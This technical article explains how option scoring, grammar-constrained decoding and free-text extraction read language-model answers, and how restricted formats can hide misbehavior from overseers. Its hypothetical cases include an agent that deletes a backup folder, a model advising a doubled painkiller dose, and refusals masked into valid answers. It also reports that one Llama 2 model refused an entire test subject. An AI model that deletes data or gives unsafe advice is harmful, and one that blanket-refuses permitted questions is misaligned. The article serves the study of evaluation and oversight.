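# Does constraining a language model's output hide misbehavior that free text would reveal?

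## What are the main ways of reading a model's answer?

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Anyone who tests a model or builds software on it has to turn its output into something a computer can handle, such as a letter to check against an answer key or a command for another program. There are three common ways to do this. A tester can compare the probabilities the model gives to a fixed set of answers, without letting it write at all. A developer can let the model write but block every token that would break a required format. Or the model can write freely, and a person or program reads the result afterwards.

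These methods can give different results for the same model on the same question. Free text also has room for things that a fixed format may not, such as a refusal or a sign that the model has misread the task. Whether a restricted method hides those things depends on how the method works.

### Tokens, logits and sampling

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word, and gives each one a number. The full list of tokens that a model can handle is its vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes one score for every entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any number, positive or negative. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

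$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. All three methods start from the resulting next-token distribution.

To produce text, the software picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. It can pick the most likely token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). With sampling, two runs on the same prompt may differ. The software repeats these steps until it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit.

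For a worked example, take a question from EleutherAI's *Prompt Formats*, part of the documentation for a widely used testing program, the LM Evaluation Harness. It asks for the capital of France and offers A. Berlin, B. Madrid, C. Paris and D. London. The prompt ends with the word "Answer:". Suppose that some model gives the following distribution for the next token (the figures are invented):

| Next token | Probability |
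|---|---|
| The | 0.41 |
| C | 0.30 |
| Paris | 0.12 |
| A | 0.05 |
| B | 0.03 |
| D | 0.02 |
| all other tokens | 0.07 |

### Comparing a fixed set of options

Restricted-logit scoring takes the permitted option with the highest probability as the model's answer. In the simplest version, the scorer looks up the four options in the table and records C, which has the highest probability at 0.30. Some tools then rescale the four probabilities to sum to one (renormalization), which doesn't change the answer.

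The scorer ignores the other 60 percent of the probability, including the most likely token, "The", which would have started a sentence. This is probably harmless here, since the sentence would most likely have ended in "Paris". Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a 2023 post by a company that hosts openly downloadable models, gives a stranger hypothetical case, in which the correct letter is the most likely of the four options but the most likely token overall is "Zygote". Letter scoring still awards the point, whereas a scorer that made the model write its answer would not.

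The post grew out of confusion over MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Three programs were reading the same questions in different ways: one compared the four letters, another had the model generate a letter as text, and the third compared full answer strings, with the letter followed by the words of the option. For a string $a$ made of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and a prompt $q$, the score is

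$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

In the example, if the full stop after "C" has probability 0.9 and "Paris" after that has probability 0.95, the string "C. Paris" has probability 0.30 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.26. Each extra token multiplies the probability by at most one, which favors short answers. To offset this, scorers often divide the sum of the log probabilities by the number of tokens or characters.

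A cloze format includes only the question in the prompt, without the options, and the scorer compares "Berlin", "Madrid", "Paris" and "London" as continuations. These variants can give different results, and small details can matter. Hugging Face's *What is model evaluation about?*, a guide for practitioners, warns that some tokenizers split a prompt and answer differently when processing them together than when processing them separately. The scorer may then look up a token sequence that the model would rarely produce.

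### Removing the tokens that break the format

In grammar-constrained decoding, the model writes its answer, but before it chooses each token, the software removes every candidate that would break a given grammar. The grammar usually comes from a schema, which lists the fields an output must have and the type of value each may hold. The output is usually in JSON, a text format for data. For example, a schema might require a JSON object with a single field, "answer", whose value is one of the four letters.

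The output has to begin with an opening brace, so the decoder keeps tokens such as `{` and `{"` and sets the probability of every other token, including "The", to zero. Only the field name can follow the brace, so the next few tokens are almost fully determined. Once the text reads `{"answer": "`, the decoder uses the model's probabilities to choose between A, B, C and D. The closing quotation mark and brace are then compulsory.

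OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how its service converts the schema into a context-free grammar, works out after every token which tokens may come next, and masks the rest. Other tools use a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states. Either method works for the four-letter schema. With deeply nested data, a finite-state machine cannot in general keep track of how many brackets are still open, while a parser for a context-free grammar can.

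Masking adds a large negative number to a token's logit, which lowers the token's probability to almost zero. Microsoft documents a manual version for the OpenAI models it hosts, called `logit_bias`, which adds a value between −100 and 100 to the logit of a chosen token. A value near −100 bans the token, and a value near 100 forces it.

Decoding under a grammar is similar to letter scoring. If the grammar allowed only a bare letter and the decoder chose greedily, the two methods would give the same result on the same prompt, since both pick the letter with the highest of the same four scores. Scoring and decoding differ when answers are several tokens long, because string scoring compares complete answers, while an ordinary decoder chooses one token at a time and cannot revise earlier choices.

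The grammar constrains only the form of the answer, so `{"answer": "A"}` and `{"answer": "C"}` are equally valid. OpenAI warns in its announcement that the values inside a valid object may still be wrong.

### Letting the model write, then extracting an answer

A free-text answer is whatever the model writes when nothing removes tokens or enforces a format. In the example, greedy decoding starts with "The" and might continue "The capital of France is Paris, so the answer is C." A program cannot compare that sentence directly with a key that reads "C". It first needs answer extraction, in which a text pattern, a trained classifier or another model turns the free text into a scorable choice. EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* describes this step as a filter between the raw response and the scorer. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, Hugging Face's guide advises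 removing the reasoning before extraction.

Extraction can also introduce errors. A pattern that takes the first standalone capital letter between A and D would record "A quick look at the map gives Paris, so C" as the answer Berlin. A model-based grader should handle such phrasing better. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka describes a grader that receives the prompt, the candidate answer and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a score or a preference. But that score is another model's prediction and can be wrong too. The big advantage of free text is that, if the tester stores the raw answer, someone can later check what the extractor did.

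### Asking for a format is different from enforcing one

A format request is an instruction in the prompt that nothing enforces, so the model can still output any token. EleutherAI's "generate" format, for example, tells the model to end its response with "The best answer is" and a letter, but the model may not do so. Stanford's HELM project, which runs a large collection of standardized tests, met this problem when it switched its MMLU test from token probabilities to generated letters. According to Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, the project switched because the interfaces of many recent models, including Claude 3, did not return probabilities. Claude 3 then replied in complete sentences, so the project added "Answer with only a single letter" to its prompt.

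Tool calls show the contrast well. In a tool call the model writes the arguments for some outside function, for example one that books flights. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* considers a booking function that needs the number of passengers as an integer. By default the model might supply the word "two", or the digit as text, and the function would fail. In strict mode the decoder permits only an integer. (Whether it is the right integer is another matter.)

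Enforcing a format limits what the model can write, whereas a request can only change what it is inclined to write. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *OMNISTRUCT*, a benchmark for structured output, that constrained decoding can guarantee a valid answer even if the model has not fully understood the format instruction. With a request alone, the same misunderstanding could produce text that does not parse, which the benchmark marks wrong. Enforcement can therefore hide the misunderstanding without correcting it.

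Many disputes about "JSON output" depend on the difference between requesting a format and enforcing it, which commercial products blur. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes an older JSON mode that guarantees valid JSON but no particular schema, and the developer still has to ask for JSON in the prompt. A newer setting enforces the schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a service that enforces the format by compiling the schema into a grammar, and also adds a system prompt that explains the format. Someone who compares results with this feature on and off is therefore testing two changes at once.

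These services also deliberately limit enforcement. Anthropic's grammar applies only to the model's direct output, not to its thinking. At both companies, a safety refusal can override the schema, and the response then includes a separate flag that software can detect. A bare decoder running on a downloaded model has no such override unless someone builds one.

An answer stem constrains a model's reply more than a request does but less than a grammar does. The tester writes the first few words of the reply, such as "The best answer is", so that the answer should come next. The model can write anything after those words.

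### Who uses which method, and why

Scoring options usually takes less compute than generating an answer, which is a strong reason to use it. Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, count the runs of the model that each method needs. Scoring one answer takes one run and scoring $K$ answers takes $K$, while generation takes a run for every token, up to a maximum $T$ that is usually far larger than $K$. Scoring by letter takes only one run, because a single distribution contains all four letters. The difference adds up for a team that tests a model repeatedly during training. Option scoring also involves no random draw, so results are easy to repeat, and there is no generated text to parse.

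Option scoring also works on base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training to follow instructions. A base model may well respond to a question with more questions. Hugging Face's guide recommends option scoring for small experiments during training, and generation as the main test once a model has had that further training. EleutherAI's program supports both, and a user can switch between them by adding a suffix to the task name, so two people can easily run the same benchmark but read the answers differently.

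Access to the model often determines which method testers can use. Microsoft says the reasoning models it hosts do not support token probabilities or `logit_bias`. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote a similar error message for GPT-5 series models, although one user got some probabilities from GPT-5.1. Restricted-logit scoring is therefore mainly a method for models with downloadable weights, and testers of hosted models usually have to let them generate text.

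Enforced formats are better suited to deployed software, where another program uses the output to fill in database fields from emails, build queries or call tools. According to Anthropic, their appeal is that the developer no longer has to deal with broken syntax, missing fields and repeated attempts. The alternative is to check the format afterwards. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* examines a set-up in which the model writes without a grammar, a validator inspects the result, and any failure goes back to the model as feedback for another try. Model-based graders can combine free text with an enforced format by reading a free-text answer and returning a verdict through a schema with a field for the score.

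### What it means for a method to hide something

Misbehavior here means any output that an overseer would want to know about, including a misunderstood task, a broken rule, a fabrication, a harmful or biased answer, or an unexpected refusal. A restricted method of reading the answer hides misbehavior if free text from the same model on the same task would show it and the restricted method's record does not. A forced format can also reveal, or even cause, a failure that free text would not show.

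Sometimes the misbehavior is missing because the model never generated the text. Suppose a medical test offers four doses of a painkiller, and the scorer compares the letters and records B, the correct answer. If the model had kept writing, it would have added that patients can safely double the dose if the pain persists. But the test stopped at the first token, so the model never generated that advice.

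In other cases the model did write the text, but the software discarded it. Suppose an agent has to return a JSON list of the files it changed. It writes "I deleted the backup folder by mistake. Here is the list:" and then the JSON. The validator rejects this answer because of the sentences before the JSON. The agent tries again with only the list, and the program keeps only the second attempt.

A method of reading answers can also turn a problem into a valid answer. Suppose a program extracts dates of birth from scanned letters, and its schema requires a date in every record. If one letter contains no date of birth, the model would have said so in free text. But the schema has no way to mark a date as missing, so the record reads 1970-01-01.

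One run can involve more than one of these, since a decoder that removes the first word of a refusal both prevents the refusal and puts a valid answer in its place. An overseer would have to detect each one differently. A log of rejected attempts would be enough to recover the confession about the backup folder. To find the advice about doubling the dose, someone would have to run the model again and let it write freely. The false birthday is harder to catch, because the database holds a well-formed date and no one has a reason to recheck the letter.

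## What information is lost when outputs are restricted?

Option scoring, grammar-constrained decoding and free text all start from the same probabilities, so we can calculate what a restricted method discards. Option scoring mostly loses the total probability the model gave to the listed options, a single number that is easy to record. Grammar-constrained decoding loses a little information at every token because it discards the probability of tokens the grammar forbids, and this can also change which valid answer comes out most often.

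### Renormalized scores and option mass

Suppose a question $q$ has a set of options $L$, each of them a single token such as "A" or "B". Renormalization gives option $a$ the score

$$s(a) = \frac{p(a \mid q)}{M}, \qquad M = \sum_{b \in L} p(b \mid q)$$

Here $M$ is the option mass, the share of next-token probability that falls on the options before rescaling. The rescaled scores sum to one whatever the value of $M$.

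A model that is about to refuse might assign a probability of 0.90 to "I" as its next token (as in "I can't help with that"), 0.06 to "A" and 0.02 to "B", with the remaining 0.02 spread over all other tokens. The option mass is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. The scorer divides 0.06 by 0.08 and reports A at 75%, although the model would have started its reply with one of the two letters only 8% of the time.

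The 75% depends only on the ratio of the probability of "A" to that of "B", which is three to one, or equivalently on the difference between their logits. The calculation doesn't include the logit of "I", so the refusal could become a thousand times more likely relative to the letters without changing the score.

A low option mass is a warning, but the tester can't identify the problem from it alone. In the earlier example about the capital of France, C had 0.30 out of an option mass of 0.40, also 75%, but the probability outside the options was mostly on harmless continuations. Even "I" is ambiguous, because "I think the answer is A" begins with the same token as a refusal. To tell the two apart, the tester has to let the model keep writing.

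A high option mass is more reassuring because it limits how often the model could have started its reply with something else. If the options hold 98% of the probability, at most 2% of replies can begin with "I can't". But the limit applies only to the start of the reply, so the model in the painkiller example could put 98% on the four letters and still recommend a double dose after giving its letter.

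### Synonyms compete with the listed answer

Sometimes the missing probability is on the right answer, in different words. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model may well favor "bathtub", which is a good answer but isn't on the list. The probability that goes to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" may score higher. This is called surface form competition because different strings with the same meaning compete for a fixed amount of probability.

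The wording of an option can determine which answer gets the highest probability. GPT-3 (a 2020 model from OpenAI) gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" when asked for the most populous nation in North America. When Holtzman and colleagues replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" became the more probable answer. They also note that generic replies such as "I don't know" often get high probability, which lowers the probabilities of all the listed answers into a range where they are unreliable.

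Their correction divides each option's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt $d$, such as "the answer is:", that leaves out the question:

$$\frac{p(a \mid q)}{p(a \mid d)}$$

In an invented example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.000001 after the neutral prompt and 0.001 after the question, so the question makes it 1,000 times more likely. "Puddle" goes from 0.0001 to 0.002, which is only 20 times more likely. The corrected scorer therefore picks "whirlpool bath".

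Changing only the scoring rule raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. The same change lowered its accuracy on an easy set of grade-school science questions from 73.5% to 63.3%.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple bound on how much this competition can matter on a given question. If the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two options, synonyms cannot have changed the winner. The paper computes option mass over whole answer strings, which comes to the same thing when each option is one token. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left over. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that would raise "puddle" only to 0.45, which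 is still below 0.55. In the refusal example, the leftover is 0.92 and the gap is 0.04, so the bound cannot rule out that synonyms changed the winner.

Raising the option mass is an easy fix to try, but it does not always improve accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three multiple-choice datasets. Listing lettered options in the prompt and adding one solved example brought option mass close to 100% for every model. Yet two of the models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate with the prompts that gave the lowest option mass. For the models with the best further training, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, accuracy rose with option mass.

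Another of their tests, in which models saw the answer options without any question, helps explain this. Average option mass on MMLU went from 0% to 67%, while accuracy changed by only about six points. Adding the question then raised option mass by about three points and accuracy by about twelve. These are old models, and the averages may be different today, but a model can evidently put most of its probability on the options without seeing a question. High option mass is therefore good evidence that the model has picked up the format, but rather weak evidence that it has understood the task.

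### Masking rescales the probabilities at every token

A grammar-constrained decoder does the same rescaling as an option scorer, but repeatedly. Say the output so far is $s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}$. The grammar permits some set of next tokens, and the model gives that set a total probability of $Z_t$, the legal mass at step $t$. The decoder removes every other token and divides the remaining probabilities by $Z_t$. A legal token therefore gets the probability

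$$P_C(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}) = \frac{p(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})}{Z_t}$$

The probability of a complete string is the product of its token probabilities. The numerators multiply to the string's original probability, and the denominators multiply to the product of the legal masses along its path:

$$P_C(s) = \frac{p(s)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

If the grammar allows only a bare letter, decoding takes one step, $Z_1$ is the option mass, and the formula gives the earlier renormalized score.

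*Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula and measures the distortion at each step as $\log(1/Z_t)$, where $Z_t$ is the total probability the model gives to legal tokens. The distortion is zero when the model was going to write a legal token anyway, and large when the decoder has to force an unlikely one. In the paper's example, the output must be a JSON object that holds a single answer. The model gave more probability to an opening like "The answer is 14", so $Z_t$ was near zero for the first few tokens and never reached 0.53.

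The forced tokens also become part of the text from which the model predicts the rest, so its answer continues an opening that it would rarely have written. In one example from Reddy and colleagues, the model gave the wrong answer, "27", a probability of 0.46 under the grammar. When it first wrote an unconstrained draft and then filled in the same JSON with the draft in view, it gave nearly all the probability to the correct answer, "14". A single example only shows that this can happen.

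Anyone who runs the model can record the legal mass at each step, which is the total probability the model gave to the tokens the constraint allowed. This takes little extra computation because the model has already computed those probabilities. Reddy and colleagues add up the logarithms of the legal masses to choose between several candidate outputs. A monitor could use the same total to find the outputs that the decoder forced the most.

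### Masking is different from keeping only valid outputs

One might expect a constrained decoder to produce whatever the model would have written, given that the output turned out valid. That would be true conditioning, and it has a different formula:

$$P(s \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{p(s)}{P(\text{valid})}$$

Conditioning on validity divides every valid string's probability by the same number, the model's total probability of writing something valid, so valid strings keep their original proportions. Masking instead divides each string's probability by the total probability of the legal tokens at each step, and the product of these divisors can differ a lot between strings.

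For example, suppose a model's first token is x with probability 0.6 or y with probability 0.4. The grammar permits both tokens but allows only one ending after each. The model would write that ending with probability 0.01 after x and 0.90 after y. Without the constraint, it produces the valid x string with probability 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 and the valid y string with probability 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36.

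True conditioning divides both probabilities by their sum, 0.366, which gives the x string 1.6% and the y string 98.4%. Masking doesn't change the first choice, since both tokens are legal, but then forces the required ending. The x string therefore gets 0.006 / 0.01 = 60% and the y string 0.36 / 0.90 = 40%. Greedy decoding is worse because it picks x every time, although the y string was originally sixty times as likely.

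Suppose a schema for expense claims accepts only "approve" (x) or "deny" (y). In free text, the model nearly always follows "approve" with a condition, such as "once the receipt arrives", which the grammar forbids. "Deny" usually stands alone. Masking cuts off the condition and records an approval 60% of the time. True conditioning discards the conditional approvals and records a denial 98.4% of the time. True conditioning is more faithful to the model's preferences *among valid outputs*, but both methods hide the invalid ones, including the model's most common free-text answer, a conditional approval (59.4%).

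The effect also appears in real models. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time in free text. When they used masking to enforce a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1, the rate fell to 30%. The first digit was often 0, which the grammar allowed, and the only way to complete the string was then 00000.

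Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) show in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that masking equals true conditioning at a given step if and only if every legal token has the same chance of leading to a valid ending. This is roughly true of permissive formats but badly wrong for some ordinary-looking ones. They tested Qwen3-8B on small JSON languages with between 3 and 24 valid strings and measured a gap between masking and true conditioning of 0.17 to 0.68 in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of outputs under the two methods. At 0.68, masking produces some set of outputs 68 percentage points more often than true conditioning would.

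Masking does not quite guarantee a valid output either. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, point out that a decoder can keep opening braces, each one legal, until it reaches the length limit with all of them still open. As far as they know, the widely used open-source tools and the commercial services all mask this way.

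### Methods that restore the true conditional distribution

Rejection sampling is the simplest method. The model writes freely, a checker discards any invalid output, and the model tries again until one passes. The results follow the true conditional distribution exactly. In the x and y example, this takes an average of 1 / 0.366, or about 2.7 attempts. It can be impractical with a demanding grammar. Nie and colleagues estimate that Qwen3-8B writes a valid string in one of their bracket-matching languages about once in ten million attempts. The advantage for an overseer is that the rejected attempts can be logged, as in the backup-folder example.

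The alternative is to correct the probabilities during decoding. Before choosing a token, the decoder multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that the model would produce a valid string if it continued freely from there. Park and colleagues call this chance expected future grammaticality. In the example, x gets 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 and y gets 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36, which are the right proportions. Ordinary masking in effect treats this chance as 1 whenever it is above zero.

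The chance is very hard to compute. Nie and colleagues prove that for general context-free grammars, computing it is at least as hard as counting the strings of a given length that a grammar accepts, a problem with no known efficient solution. Practical methods therefore have to estimate the chance.

Park and colleagues estimate it from earlier outputs. Their algorithm, ASAp, begins as ordinary masking. After each output, it goes back through the tokens, checks how much probability the model had put on illegal ones, and lowers its estimates accordingly. Once it has produced 00000, for instance, its estimate for starting with 0 drops close to zero, and it will rarely start that way again. They prove that the estimates converge to the true values, but convergence can be slow, and on some tasks 2,000 samples barely helped. The effect on correctness was mixed. On one programming task, ASAp produced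 1,588 correct programs and masking produced 12. On another, where ASAp had converged poorly, it produced 69 and masking produced 363.

The 2025 paper *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes a changed output and decides whether to accept it. Two 2026 papers with authors at UCLA present methods meant to avoid most of this repeated sampling. Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text, to imitate the language model. With the simpler model, it is feasible to calculate the exact chance of a valid ending. The decoder uses this chance to steer a group of partial outputs, dropping unpromising ones and copying others. Their method also removes any token that would make it impossible to finish within the length limit, so the unclosed braces cannot occur.

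In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues train an even smaller model, a classifier that predicts from the parser's state at each token whether the finished output will be valid. They train it on 1,000 free-text outputs for each grammar, and the decoder multiplies its prediction into the masked probabilities. With a small neural network as the classifier, this method came closer to the true distribution than plain masking on 11 of 14 grammars, and closer than ASAp on all 14, although they had to stop ASAp after 100 samples. Decoding with a simpler classifier took 2.5 seconds per output on average, against 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. The results were less clear on four database queries, and masking was the best method for one of them.

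These methods are all designed to produce valid strings in the right proportions. But unless someone separately records $P(\text{valid})$, the output doesn't show whether the model, without the constraint, would have written something valid 99% of the time or once in ten million attempts.

### A proof that masking cannot lower accuracy

With all this distortion, masking might be expected to make models less accurate. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions it cannot. The proof is short. Fix the prompt and any reasoning that the model has already written. Suppose exactly one string $s^*$ counts as correct, and the grammar permits it. Without a grammar, expected accuracy is the probability of that string, $p(s^*)$. With masking, it is

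$$\frac{p(s^*)}{Z_1^* Z_2^* \cdots Z_T^*}$$

where $Z_t^*$ is the legal mass at step $t$ on the way to the correct string. Every legal mass is above zero and at most one, so dividing by them cannot make the number smaller. It becomes larger if the decoder removes any token with positive probability along that path.

The proof concerns sampling, but the result also holds for greedy decoding. If the correct token is the most likely at every step, it is still the most likely after the decoder removes other tokens.

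At each step, $1 - Z_t^*$ is the probability that the model gave to illegal tokens, so all of the improvement comes from removing invalid outputs. In the refusal example, if A is the correct answer, restricting the decoder to A and B raises accuracy from 6% to 75%. The model hasn't learned anything and would still refuse 90% of the time if allowed to write freely, so the constrained score doesn't reflect its unconstrained behavior. The more a schema rules out, the larger this gain can be.

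The same division also raises the probability of every *wrong* string that the grammar permits. In the x and y example, suppose the y string is correct:

| Outcome | One free-text attempt | Masking | True conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36% | 40% | 98.4% |
| Wrong but valid | 0.6% | 60% | 1.6% |
| Invalid | 63.4% | 0% | 0% |

Consistent with the theorem, masking raises accuracy from 36% to 40%, but it also raises the share of wrong answers that look valid from 0.6% to 60%. Most free-text outputs would have failed to parse, and someone would probably have investigated, whereas masked outputs always parse. The table also shows that the theorem compares masking with a single free attempt. A developer who discards invalid outputs and tries again gets the true conditional distribution, and in this case does far better than masking.

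The proof assumes that only one string is correct, whereas people usually accept several. Suppose the answer is 0.5, and a model writes "Half" 50% of the time, "0.5" 20% of the time and a wrong number 30% of the time. A human grader would score it at 70%. If the grammar permits any number but no words, the decoder removes "Half", and accuracy drops to 20 / (20 + 30) = 40%. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this result by counting a correct answer as wrong if it breaks the required format. Under that rule, masking raises the model's accuracy from 20% to 40%.

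They apply the rule strictly, so correct JSON counts as a failure if the model wraps it in a code fence (the markers that set off code in a chat reply), even though much software would accept it. They concede that this may seem harsh but say a schema should permit every format its designer considers correct. That is sensible advice, but the theorem then depends on schema designers following it. Accuracy can fall when they don't. In one of their own small tests, they told models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but let the decoder accept only other words, such as "Good" or "Bad", and one model's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%.

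Fixing the reasoning is a strong assumption too. It fits a system in which the model thinks freely and the grammar governs only the final answer. If the model has to reason inside the JSON, the grammar can change the reasoning itself, and Nguyen and colleagues agree that the effect could then go either way. (In their experiments, they trace most of the accuracy lost with structured formats to differences in prompts and requested formats rather than to masking.)

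The assumption that matters most for hidden misbehavior is that the grammar permits the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues say this usually holds in practice, because a designer can let the answer field take any text. A refusal would fit in such a field, but not in one that accepts only A or B, or only a whole number from 0 to 999, the restriction they use for a set of competition mathematics problems.

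The model in the earlier example refuses with probability 0.90. If refusing is right, perhaps because the question asks which of two drugs would be harder to detect in a poisoning, the model responds correctly about 90% of the time in free text. Under a grammar that permits only A or B, refusals and all other correct responses have a probability of exactly zero. Restoring the true conditional distribution would not help, since it also covers only A and B. The decoder returns A three times out of four, just as it would for a model that never refused.

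## How often do option scores disagree with what the model writes?

The refusing model in these examples is invented, but Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found a real one that behaved in much the same way. In *My Answer is C*, they gave multiple-choice questions to six chat models. For each question, they recorded the option letter with the highest probability as the first token of the reply. Then they let the model write and recorded the answer in its text. The models, all now old, were three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and three models from Mistral.

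### What the 2024 studies found

Some of the questions came from MMLU, and another 414 were Pew Research Center survey questions about public issues, which have no correct answer. The researchers presented each survey question with its options in ten different orders. They also used four format instructions. The mildest was to select one option, two stricter ones were to give only a letter or to start with a letter, and the fourth included a template ending in "Answer: C". They trained a classifier on hand-labeled replies to identify the answers in the free text. It was right 99% of the time, compared with 55% for simple string matching.

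On the survey questions, the mismatch rate was 66.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters) and 13.3% for the largest (70 billion). Telling the models more strictly to answer with a letter lowered the rate for five of the six, but not to zero.

Refusals caused much of the disagreement. The smallest Llama 2 model refused to answer up to 51.4% of the survey questions, while the largest refused fewer than 10%. The scorer counted "Refused" as one of the options, but that does not detect refusals that a model writes in its own words.

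Much of the mismatch was unrelated to safety. With the "Answer: C" template, first-token scoring recorded C for the largest Llama 2 model about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt asked the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread much more evenly. The template apparently raised the probability of the letter C without changing the opinions the model wrote.

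The most striking case came from "moral scenarios", an MMLU subject that asks whether people in short stories did something clearly wrong. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in it, so its free-text score was zero. First-token scoring still assigned the model an answer to each question and marked that answer correct whenever the letter matched the key. Someone who saw only the first-token scores could not have known that the model was refusing the whole subject.

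Over MMLU as a whole, however, the same model scored higher from its text (41.0%) than from first tokens (34.9%), with a mismatch rate of 51.4%. First-token scoring therefore understated the model's knowledge on average, while also hiding a complete refusal.

The companion study, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, tested how well each way of reading the answer holds up when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. The researchers added typos, swapped letters and words, reordered the options and added new ones. They measured consistency with entropy,

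$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i$$

where $P_i$ is the share of runs that gave answer $i$. It is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two. When the researchers reordered the options, the smallest Llama 2 model had an entropy of 1.04 by first token and 0.68 by text. Google's Gemma 7B had 0.87 and 0.56. Mistral 7B had 0.52 either way. Adding the options "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know" changed the first-token choice on up to nearly 70% of questions, far more often than it changed the written answer. Mistral was again the exception, at about 25% for both.

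One reason for the difference is that Gemma usually began its reply by repeating the word "Answer:", so the letter was not the first token. Its mismatch rate was 56.8%, the highest of the four models in the study, and it scored 30.2% on MMLU by first token and 50.8% by text. Reading the third token instead helped only a little. An answer stem is another way to put the letter in the position being scored. Mistral replied with a single letter as requested, and its first-token and text scores were nearly the same.

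The consistency figures somewhat overstate how reliable free text is, because a model that refuses every version of a question counts as perfectly consistent. In "moral scenarios", the smallest Llama 2 model's written answers showed no bias toward any option position because it refused all 895 questions. Still, first-token scoring clearly did worst on models that don't start their answers with a letter, and the tester could have spotted those models by checking option mass.

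### Large gaps in a 2026 audit

Newer models still show large gaps between the two methods, at least in some test set-ups. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, September 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks on ten models. On two of the benchmarks, it compared log-probability scores with scores from generated text for the eight models with downloadable weights. The other two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not expose the necessary probabilities.

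The table gives the accuracy of four models on RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions. The last column comes from a later run in which the auditors standardized the prompt and chat format, left room for reasoning and had GPT-5.4 read the answers. (It averages the benchmark's five tasks.)

| Model | Log probability | Generated text | Generated text, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
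| Gemma-4 | 86.6% | 45.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 59.2% | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS | 26.7% | 25.5% | 84.7% |
| Llama-3.3 | 84.8% | 85.1% | 85.1% |

The median gap between the first two columns across all eight models was only 2.8 points. Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6 are outliers in opposite directions. The audit's appendix suggests a more mundane explanation for Gemma-4's gap than that the model can identify the right answers but fails to give them when it writes.

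The benchmark's stop sequence, a string that ends generation as soon as the model produces it, cannot explain these gaps because the auditors removed it for the comparison above. Under the original settings, RedSage-Bench stopped generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 puts a line break in the reasoning before its answer, so it returned nothing and scored 0%.

The method of extracting answers from replies explains some low scores, but not Gemma-4's. The auditors applied the benchmark's three extraction rules to the same stored replies. Gemma-4 scored 2.1% when the whole reply had to match the answer key, 45.6% when it only had to start with the right letter, and 45.7% when a text pattern was used to find the answer. Exact matching was clearly a bad rule, but the other two rules still gave scores far below 86.6%.

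The score recovered only when the auditors generated new answers under the standardized settings. The low figure therefore mostly reflects how the test elicited and extracted answers, and gives little reason to think that Gemma-4 lacks the knowledge or willingness to answer. The auditors changed several settings together, so we don't know which one lowered the score. Across all ten models on this benchmark, though, changing how answers were generated reordered the ranking more than changing how they were extracted (rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.72, where 1 means no reordering).

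For Qwen3.6, the standardized run supports the generated score, and the log-probability score looks wrong. One plausible reason, which the audit did not test, is that the model normally reasons before it answers, while letter scoring uses the probabilities before any reasoning. On the other benchmark, 100 computer-security questions from MMLU, the gap was reversed. The same model scored 80% by log probability and 57% from text, so there is evidently no fixed correction for converting one kind of score into the other.

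GPT-OSS is the case I'd expect most testers to miss.

Its two original scores are barely a point apart, but this agreement isn't reassuring because both are about what guessing among four options would give. Under the standardized settings, it scored 84.7%.

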